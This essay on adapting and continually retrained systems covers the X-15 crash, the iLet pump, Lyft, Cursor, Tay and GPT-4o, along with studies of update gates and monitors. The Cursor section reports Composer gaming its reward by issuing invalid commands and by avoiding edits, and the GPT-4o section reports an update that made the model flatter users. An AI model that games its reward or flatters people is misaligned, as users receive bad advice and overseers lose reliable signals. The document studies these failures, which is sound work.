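In a plane's control system, the gain sets how far the tail moves to correct an error in the plane's rate of rotation. With a gain of 0.4, an error of 10 degrees a second moves the tail by 4 degrees. Thin air calls for a high gain, but in thick air a high gain makes the plane overcorrect and oscillate. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the third, which had a controller that set its own. The controller raised the gain until the control surfaces began to tremble, a sign that the plane was close to instability, and lowered it if the trembling grew beyond a preset size. It could therefore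 adjust to changes in the air without measuring the air.

The controller adjusted a few numbers by a fixed rule rather than fitting a model to examples. Its history is therefore not evidence about forgetting or poisoned training data, but it shows what can happen when a machine changes itself based on a measurement that can be misleading.

Engineers limited the controller by setting a highest and a lowest gain, and by running fixed-gain channels alongside the adaptive ones so that the total gain could not fall too low. The pilot could also switch the controller off. Pilots preferred the adaptive plane above the atmosphere and during re-entry, and found the planes about equal in the rest of the flight. In 65 flights, only two lasting faults affected the controller's performance. Eight other electronic components failed without any pilot noticing, partly because a working channel could raise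 its gain to make up for a lost one, which kept the plane steady but hid the fault.

NASA also found that a large, fast command from the pilot could swamp the signal the controller used to detect trembling, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. On two flights the plane was briefly uncontrollable in roll because the system was using all the tail's movement to control pitch.

### The flight of November 15, 1967

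Major Michael Adams died on the adaptive plane's 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the sequence of events in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | An experiment in a wingtip pod starts arcing and disturbs the plane's electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 2 min 21 s | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
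| 3 min 18 s | Ground control says the plane is in "real good shape" |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The plane leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The adaptive controller begins driving the control surfaces back and forth at full speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The plane starts to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing set off the accident and that the loads from the controller's oscillation destroyed the plane. Managers had not required anyone to test the experiment under flight conditions before installing it. Ground control could very likely have saved the plane by ending the mission when the malfunctions appeared. Adams was also supposed to turn off the adaptive controller when he switched to direct control of the plane's small steering rockets, but evidently forgot. Turning it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

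Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. It was also the only fatal accident in the X-15's 199 flights. If every flight had been equally dangerous, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of the accident happening on one of the adaptive plane's 65 flights, so the count alone does not show that the adaptive controller was more dangerous than a fixed one. The evidence against the adaptive controller comes from flight records of what it did in the 17 seconds before the plane began to break up.

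### A pump that learns one person's needs

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar. Too little damages the body over years, and too much can cause unconsciousness within hours. The right dose differs from person to person and changes with age, illness and exercise. The iLet, a wearable pump also known as a bionic pancreas, takes readings from a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose itself. It needs less input from the user than other automated pumps, according to Children's National Hospital's *Multicenter trial finds bionic pancreas improves Type 1 diabetes management*.

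The device may change only how much insulin it gives. The user or doctor sets the glucose target, and what the device learns from one wearer does not affect anyone else. Sparrow and colleagues exempted this kind of learning from research rules. But the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. The developers have also designed a version that gives glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar, but the trial tested the insulin-only version.

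*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* compared the device with standard care for 13 weeks in adults and children. The main measure was HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months.

| | iLet | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 219 | 107 |
| HbA1c at the start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| HbA1c after 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Severe low-glucose events per 100 participant-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

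After adjustment, HbA1c was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on severe low blood sugar is much weaker. Over 13 weeks, the two rates correspond to about 10 events among the iLet users and 3 among the others. With so few events, the true rate with the iLet could be anywhere from about half to about six times the standard rate. The sensor readings are more reassuring, because both groups spent about the same share of time at dangerously low levels. Nobody in either group developed diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency caused by too little insulin. But by the calculation for clean tests, finding no cases among the 219 iLet users rules out only a 13-week risk above about 1.4%.

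The trial is the best-controlled evidence from any of these systems. A public research institute was the main funder, according to NIH's *Bionic pancreas improves type 1 diabetes management* (2022). The trial does not isolate the effect of learning, though, because it compared the iLet with standard care, which meant any method of delivering insulin plus a continuous glucose monitor. Nobody tested an iLet that learned a wearer's needs for a few weeks and then stopped, so the benefit may come largely from automatic dosing and only partly from continued adaptation.

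### Matching drivers to riders

The evidence from Lyft, a ride-hailing company, has a similar gap, although the experiment was far larger. Every few seconds, Lyft's software collects the waiting riders and available drivers and decides whom to pair. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a program Lyft added in 2021 that learns as it makes these matches.

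The program estimates how much an available driver at each place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. It then scores each possible trip. Leaving out cancellations and a discount for later earnings, the score is

score = fare + expected earnings at the destination − expected earnings here

Suppose drivers downtown can expect to earn $100, drivers at the airport $120 and drivers in a suburb $60. A $20 trip from downtown to the airport scores 40, while a $30 trip to the suburb scores −10. The software ranks the airport trip higher, although the fare is lower, because the driver can expect to earn more after arriving there.

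After each match, the program moves its estimate for the starting point a small fraction of the way toward the score. If the fraction is 0.05, the airport trip raises the downtown estimate from $100 to $102. The estimate falls when drivers wait without a rider. In Miami, the estimates rose around New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and fell back within days.

Lyft lets the learning change only the estimates, and the rules that pair each driver with at most one rider stay fixed. The engineers built the estimates as a weighted sum of factors such as location, time and vehicle type. They decided against a neural network because they judged it not transparent enough for such a critical system.

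Testing the program was the hardest part. Companies usually run an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old one. At Lyft both groups would have shared drivers, so an improvement for one group would have affected the other. The engineers therefore switched whole regions back and forth between the two algorithms, in what is called a switchback experiment. They chose the algorithm for a period at random, used the other one in the next period, and reversed the order the following week. They also discarded data around each switch. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so the periods had to be unusually long.

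Lyft tested the learning program in an experiment that ran for a month in all its regions. With the program, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the added revenue at more than $30 million a year.

Behdin and colleagues cite these results to argue that deployed systems should never stop learning. But the algorithm that Lyft replaced neither looked ahead nor learned continuously, so the experiment tested both changes at once. Azagirre and colleagues mention systems elsewhere that learn similar estimates from stored data and keep them fixed for about a week. The experiment did not include such a system, which might have achieved much of the same gain.

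### A code editor that updates every few hours

Cursor Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor, predicts the next change a programmer will make and suggests it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and users accept or ignore each suggestion almost at once. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on these responses.

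In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to stay silent when its chance of being right is lower. The method needs responses to the current version of the model, because responses to an older version no longer give a correct direction for the next update. Cursor therefore takes only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data on it. Each version is fixed until the next replaces it, so despite the title, this is periodic retraining on a very short cycle.

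The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. However, acceptance does not show that the code was correct or secure.

In 2026 Cursor applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands on its own. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor tests each version for significant regressions before releasing it. In an A/B test, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

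Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward on two occasions. At first, the training process discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command. If success earns 1 and failure −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, while issuing an invalid command avoids the penalty. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and the engineers stopped this by counting such commands as failures. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply if the engineers had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

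Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training, because real users complain. That is true of failures users can see. They add the condition that the reward must capture what users want, and in both episodes it did not. They do not report how long either episode lasted. A model can also learn to game its reward before release. Cursor found that Composer 2.5 did so in unexpected ways on synthetic training tasks, and locking that model before release would have preserved any habits it had learned there.

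### A chatbot that strangers led astray

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with the public on Twitter and soon posted racist and abusive messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 posts. That is about 100 posts a minute, far too many for staff to read before they appeared.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a popular example of the danger of learning from users, but how much it had learned is unclear. Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and a "critical oversight", but according to PCWorld he did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users could tell Tay to repeat a phrase, and that it would then add the phrase to its vocabulary. If most of the offensive posts were repetition, a locked chatbot with the same feature would have produced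 them too. According to Wikipedia, a journalist also suspected that staff were editing some of the replies by hand, which makes the posts poor evidence of how the software behaved.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's case is better documented. GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, did not learn while people used it, but OpenAI released new versions retrained partly on users' ratings. An update that reached all users on April 25, 2025, caused the model to flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

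In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had seemed beneficial on its own.

An example with made-up scores shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan.

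| | Main signal | User rating | Combined, 80% main | Combined, 50% main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Training favours honest criticism when the main signal has 80% of the weight and flattery when it has 50%, although neither signal has changed. The switch happens when the main signal's share falls below 60%, so a developer who increased the weight of user ratings in small steps might see little change until then.

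The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test relied on users' ratings, preferences and usage, so, like the new training signal, it would favor flattery if users enjoyed it. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users.

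Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see the problem in early use. They changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The bad update was therefore in full use for about four days. In the earlier comparison of net risk, a bad release that lasted a month worsened the average only slightly, but that calculation did not include how many people a release reaches. OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It did not estimate how many of them the update harmed. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the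 measured results are good.

### What the systems had in common

The table compares the systems on four points that might explain why some did better than others.

| System | What could change | Measure of success | Fallback | Cost of one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 | A few gains | Trembling of the control surfaces, measured continuously | Manual control, if the pilot switched the controller off | Loss of the plane and pilot |
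| iLet | One person's insulin dose | Glucose sensor, every few minutes | Another pump or injections | Severe low blood sugar |
| Lyft | Estimates of drivers' earnings | Completed trips and fares | The previous algorithm | A poor match or a longer wait |
| Cursor Tab | The whole model | Accepted suggestions, within seconds | An earlier version | An unwanted suggestion |
| Tay | Unclear | None published | Switching it off | An offensive post in public |
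| GPT-4o | The whole model | Users' ratings, among other signals | The previous version, within about a day | Bad advice, repeated in many conversations |

A fast measure of success is useful only if it is also reliable. OpenAI had many ratings within days, but they favored the faulty behavior. The X-15's controller received its signal continuously but misread it when the pilot's commands were large. The iLet's sensor comes closest to measuring what matters, because it measures glucose, and an abnormal glucose level is itself dangerous.

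Restricting what can change helped at Lyft but was not enough for the X-15, where changes to a handful of gains could destroy the plane. The plane's fallback depended on its pilot, Adams, who was already dealing with a spin, failed instruments and a misleading display. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA conference paper, says that the violent motion incapacitated him. Lyft's engineers had repeatedly switched back to the old algorithm during the experiment, so they knew that it worked.

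Errors at Lyft and Cursor were the least serious, so their success is limited evidence about how adaptive systems would perform in hospitals or aircraft. Azagirre and colleagues write that companies mostly confine this kind of learning to games, simulations and fairly low-risk uses. The iLet is the only clear success here in which one error could kill, and it learns from direct measurements of a single person. These six systems differ in too many ways to show which of the four points matters most.

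### Which cases become public

These systems are also unrepresentative of adaptive systems in general. Companies write about the ones that worked. Most of Azagirre's co-authors worked for Lyft, and the paper's keywords include the Edelman Award, a prize for successful applications of operations research. Journalists write about failures that the public can see, as they did with Tay. Neither writes about a pump that adapts uneventfully or a fraud filter that slowly gets worse.

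Suppose that 1,000 adaptive systems are in use, 40 succeed well enough for their owners to publish the results, and 10 fail in public. A reader of the published cases would count 10 failures in 50, or 20%. With the same published cases, the true share would be 1% if no other systems failed, and 21% if another 200 failed without anyone outside noticing.

Retellings can also simplify the causes of the crash. The caption on Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* attributes it to a "non-robust adaptive controller" and omits the untested experiment, the ground controllers' reassurances and the confusing display. It also describes a newer adaptive controller as much more robust. By contrast, a locked model that slowly becomes less accurate rarely produces a single event that anyone would investigate. Even the Epic Sepsis Model, which performed badly from the start, was in use before outside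 researchers measured how many cases it missed.

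## Tests of safeguards for updating a model

Researchers have tested whether careful rules would keep bad updates away from users, mostly in simulations and on historical data. These tests address the question more directly than the published successes and failures, which cannot answer it. The results matter because most people who defend adaptation support it only when it is controlled.

### Testing a candidate before release

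An update gate lets a candidate version replace the current model only if it passes a test. Makers who want a predetermined change control plan in the United States have to describe such a test in advance, but the FDA's 2019 proposal did not say what the test should look like. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) designed and simulated several gates in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

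Their gates are based on a model's specificity and its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags. A candidate is acceptable if it is better on one measure and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other. The developer locks each candidate when submitting it, and the gate tests it only on patients who arrive afterwards. This is a form of shadow testing, in which a new version runs on live cases before anyone acts on its output.

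Such a test needs many patients. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the current model, but the two disagree on 10% of ill patients. To have an 80% chance of showing that the candidate's sensitivity is at most 5 points lower, at the usual 5% error level, a hospital needs about 250 ill patients with known outcomes. The American lung-transplant records include about 60 deaths a quarter, so collecting enough cases from them would take about a year.

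### How small losses add up

If each update is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, a series of updates can make a model much worse. Statisticians who compare new drugs with existing ones call this bio-creep. For example, suppose each update lowers one performance measure by 2.5 points and raises another by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates. After every two updates, both measures are 1.25 points lower.

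| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Against the previous version | Against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | | |
| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | Acceptable | Worse on both |
| 8 | 75% | 75% | Acceptable | Worse on both |

Feng and colleagues simulated candidates that worsened in this way, and candidates that improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. In a third simulation, the developer refitted the same model on a growing set of records. The table gives sensitivity under five policies.

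| Policy | Worsening candidates, at the end | Fluctuating candidates, at the end | Growing data, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

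Comparing candidates with the latest version allowed bio-creep. Comparing them with the original prevented it but let later updates undo the model's improvements. Requiring a candidate to be acceptable against every approved version avoided both problems. This policy delayed good updates, which lowered average sensitivity by about 10 points compared with approving every candidate, but it still did far better than never updating.

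Repeated testing also lets bad candidates through by luck. If a barely unacceptable candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 such candidates passes is 64%. The strictest policy therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds, and each test uses up part of this error budget until the test is more than 15 rounds old. With monthly rounds, this would mean at most about one bad approval every six years on average. The budget does not limit how harmful that approval could be. A budget that had to last forever would eventually stop all updates, so Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years.

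### When the patients change too

The proofs behind these policies assume that the patient population stays the same, although drift is a main reason for updating. In another simulation, the current model and the candidates improved and worsened in cycles, at opposite times. Every candidate was worse on average, yet the strictest gate sometimes approved one while it was temporarily ahead. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 69% with the gate and 71% with the original model. The final figures, 63% and 77%, exaggerate the harm because the simulation ended at a bad moment for the approved model.

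Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a method that adjusts how readily it approves updates as evidence accumulates. It can also decline to make a prediction, for instance by leaving the case to a doctor, which adds a fixed loss δ. If δ is 0.2 of an error, the average loss stays below 0.2 plus a small margin, even when the candidate updates are poor. In simulations, the method declined more often when performance dropped frequently and approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable. The guarantee assumes that the correct answers are available in every round and that conditions change by no more than a known limit from one round to the next, which a pandemic could easily exceed.

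### Recalibration with a guarantee

In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) let a model's correction change continually but limit the harm this can do. Their method starts with a range of plausible values for the recalibration formula's two parameters, a and b, centred on those of the original model. As each outcome becomes known, the method shifts that range using Bayes' rule. A narrower starting range keeps the predictions closer to the locked model's and makes them change more slowly.

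They measure loss as −ln of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Leaving out constants, they prove that the average loss exceeds the locked model's by no more than

(d/T) × ln(1 + T/d)

where d is the number of parameters that can change and T is the number of patients. With two parameters and 500 patients the formula gives 0.022, and with 5,000 patients it gives 0.003. With 12 parameters and 500 patients it gives 0.09. The guarantee is therefore useful for recalibration but means little for a large neural network that changes all its parameters. It holds however the patients change.

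The method can also combine a locked model with one that developers keep refitting. To test this safeguard, Feng and colleagues simulated 500 patients and deliberately spoiled the refits after the first 100. The combined model got worse at first, then recovered as the method reduced the weight of the refitted model. Its average AUROC was 0.658, compared with 0.624 for the locked model.

They then replayed 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco hospital system between 2012 and 2020, predicting which patients would be diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition.

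| Method | AUROC | Calibration error (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.904 | 1.526 |
| Bayesian recalibration | 0.906 | 0.693 |
| Regular refits without a safeguard | 0.924 | 0.657 |
| Locked and refitted models combined | 0.924 | 0.429 |

The combined model ranked patients as well as the refitted model alone and was better calibrated, so the safeguard did not reduce performance here. But the locked model was a weak comparison, because its developers had fitted it to only 2,500 admissions with 92 diagnoses.

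Like other regret bounds, the guarantee covers only average performance. To extend it to a particular group of patients, the hospital must run a separate copy of the method for that group. The guarantee also depends on recorded outcomes, so it does not protect against feedback loops.

### When a monitor and a learner share the same errors

Gates and recalibration control how a model changes, while a monitor alerts the model's owner when something has gone wrong. The monitor can be given the same errors that guide the updates. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on three frozen models that forecast 96 time steps ahead, using five public datasets covering electrical transformers, weather, electricity use and traffic. A small program, the adapter, corrected each frozen forecast with a slope and an intercept for every step, and updated these 192 numbers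 as the true values arrived.

The textbook version of the monitor works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money:

1. It turns the errors in each 96-step forecast into one score, which is higher when the errors are larger than expected.
2. It calculates p, the share of earlier scores that are higher than the new one.
3. It multiplies its money by ε × p^(ε − 1), where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, while a p of 0.25 leaves it unchanged.
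4. It raises an alarm if the money reaches 20.

The real monitor averages the results for 19 values of ε. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, these bets break even on average. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance of reaching 20 to one in 20, however long the monitor runs.

Overlapping forecasts break this condition. Forecasts made an hour apart share 95 of their 96 true values, so one odd hour affects 96 scores in a row. Two scores in the top 1% would multiply the money by 25 and set off an alarm. The chance of this is one in 10,000 if the scores are independent, but close to one in 100 if the second is almost a copy of the first.

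To isolate the effect, Han and colleagues generated artificial data in which nothing changed. They ran the monitor 60 times with independent errors and 60 times with errors reused across overlapping forecasts. The guarantee allows about three false alarms in 60 runs.

| What produced the scores | Runs with an alarm, independent errors | Runs with an alarm, reused errors |
|---|---|---|
| A scorer that knew the true process | 2 or 3 | 58 or 59 |
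| An adapter that was learning | 1 or 2 | 54 or 55 |

Keeping only every 96th score restores the guarantee when the scorer uses the true process. With a learning adapter, it made false alarms much rarer but did not restore the guarantee, because each score still depends on everything the adapter has learned.

False alarms matter because the system acts on them. After an alarm, the adapter reduced its confidence in what it had learned and adapted faster for 50 steps. Han and colleagues ran 450 tests, most of them with deliberately corrupted feedback. When the adapter received the true values immediately, its forecasts became wildly wrong in 60 runs with the monitor and in none without it. With realistic delays, this happened in two runs with the monitor and one without it, so the response did much less damage.

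### Did the adapter help at all?

Nobody can know all 96 true values when the forecast is made, so Han and colleagues tested two realistic kinds of feedback. The adapter either waited for all 96 values or used each one as it arrived. Its error was higher than the frozen model's in 29 of the 30 comparisons. Its median error was 60% higher when it waited and 34% higher when it did not. When the adapter received all 96 true values at forecast time, its error was lower than the frozen model's in 12 of 15 comparisons. Giving a model the answers too early can reverse a test's conclusion. The lung-transplant replay had a weaker form of this flaw.

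A different published method reduced error in all 12 comparisons outside the weather data, so the result does not show that adapting forecasts is generally harmful. When the researchers introduced a large, lasting change, the adapter's error outside the weather data was 16% to 73% of the frozen model's, but it still failed badly on the weather data.

### A frozen copy as a reference

The same lasting change revealed another weakness of monitoring a learner by its own errors. The adapter corrected for the change within 96 steps, and its errors then looked normal. A second type of monitor raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it used the frozen model's errors, but in none when it used the adapter's. It raised no alarms in the 45 matching runs without a change. If an electrical transformer began to overheat, for example, an adaptive forecast might follow the rising temperature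 so well that its monitor never raised an alarm.

A frozen copy takes little computing to run, but deciding what to do when its errors rise is harder. Han and colleagues tried pausing the adapter when a rise in errors set off an alarm and, in one version, using the frozen forecast meanwhile. This helps if the feedback is corrupt, but if the world has changed, it brings back a model that is now wrong. They found a trade-off between the two cases in their tests, and an operator cannot tell from the alarm alone which one applies.

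Mixing the two forecasts avoids an abrupt switch. The weight on the adapter is

w = e^(−ηA) / (e^(−ηA) + e^(−ηF))

where A and F are the total past errors of the adapter and the frozen model, and η sets how quickly the weight responds. With delayed feedback, the mixture's error was within 0.3% of the frozen model's at the median and 17.7% higher at worst. An earlier version with a poorly chosen η had been up to 863% worse. The mixture still relies on correct feedback. When the researchers shifted the reported true values during 5% of the test, it did much worse than the frozen model, because the false values favoured the adapter.

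Rollback restores an old version completely, as periodic resets do in test-time adaptation. In 2019, Feng and colleagues simulated gates without rollback because they assumed that companies would not want to return to an older model. Goodman and colleagues keep a reserved copy of the network while another copy learns. The learning copy replaces the reserved one only if it meets the safety standards and a person approves the change, though the operator can switch off the approval requirement. Their experiments did not test how well these conditions catch bad updates.

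Hospitals also have little guidance on when to withdraw a model. Davis and colleagues list unanswered questions, such as whether a hospital should pause a tool that has become less accurate for one demographic group. They add that doctors and nurses may notice that a tool is failing before monitoring detects the problem.

### Monitoring without correct answers

A monitor for test-time adaptation has no correct answers to compare with the model's predictions, so *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's uncertainty instead. If 4% of predictions on labelled old data were uncertain but correct, and 40% of predictions on new data are uncertain, then at least 36% of the new predictions are probably wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when this minimum, after an allowance for chance, exceeds the old error rate by a set amount. Because methods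 such as Tent make a model more confident, the monitor resets its definition of "uncertain" after each update, using 1,000 labelled old cases.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods. It raised no alarm on ordinary images, or on satellite photographs where errors rose but stayed within the limit. On severely damaged images, it raised an alarm within 25 batches for every method. It also detected the collapse of a model that the researchers had deliberately destabilized. It failed with methods that adapt only the network's last layer until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a different signal.

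These results do not contradict those of Han and colleagues, because Schirmer and colleagues assume that cases arrive independently. Their guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm, which they set at 20%, but not the chance of missing a failure. Like other monitors that work without correct answers, this one would raise no alarm if those answers changed while the inputs did not. Checking that uncertainty still separates right answers from wrong ones requires new labelled cases.

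The monitor also checks the average error since release, which can delay an alarm. If a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 30%, the average does not pass a 15% limit until about 333 batches later.

### Fallbacks and safety arguments

In some systems, a simple fixed rule can contain a bad update. A factory vehicle that is moving at 2 metres per second and can slow by 1 metre per second each second needs 2 metres to stop, plus 1 metre if it takes half a second to react. A fixed controller could brake whenever a distance sensor detected something within 3 metres, regardless of the learned vision system's output. Engineers can verify such a rule once and keep it through every update, as long as the speed, brakes and sensor stay the same. Goodman and colleagues mention monitors that switch to a safe behaviour, but their experiments tested only monitoring and retraining.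 The approach also requires a safe fallback action, which a sepsis alert does not have.

When a vehicle's speed changes, engineers need to know which parts of their safety case to revisit. Cheng and colleagues propose software that identifies these parts using labels, such as "braking distance", attached to each piece of evidence. Doubling the vehicle's speed quadruples its braking distance, which could invalidate the claim that a vehicle behind it will always stop in time. Processing camera images more often only shortens the distance travelled before braking, so the safety argument still holds. Cheng and colleagues tried a prototype on one example but did not measure how much of the affected evidence it would miss. They suggest repeating some tests in case the original argument had gaps.

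### Locked models need monitors too

A locked model avoids bad updates, but somebody still has to notice when it goes out of date. In their 2022 paper on hospital quality control, Feng and colleagues recommend control charts, which factories use to separate ordinary variation from real faults. One common chart keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + error rate − expected rate − allowance)

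Suppose the expected error rate is 10%, the allowance is 1 point and the alarm limit is 5. Monthly error rates of 12%, 13%, 12% and 14% give running totals of 1, 3, 4 and 7, so the alarm goes off in the fourth month, although no single month looks alarming. Staff then have to find the cause, which might be a new treatment guideline or a broken data feed. Feng and colleagues suggest also following hospital announcements, because staff can often anticipate a change in policy.

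Locking a model does not make its errors independent. Han and colleagues tested frozen forecasting models without any adapter, and the models' errors set off the textbook monitor in all 45 runs on real data. Some of those alarms may have reflected real changes, but the errors were so closely related that the monitor's guarantee did not apply. Hospital models that score the same patient repeatedly, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, probably have a similar problem, because hundreds of predictions can share one outcome. Counting each hospital stay once would remove the most direct overlap, but the hospital would need longer to collect enough evidence for an alarm.
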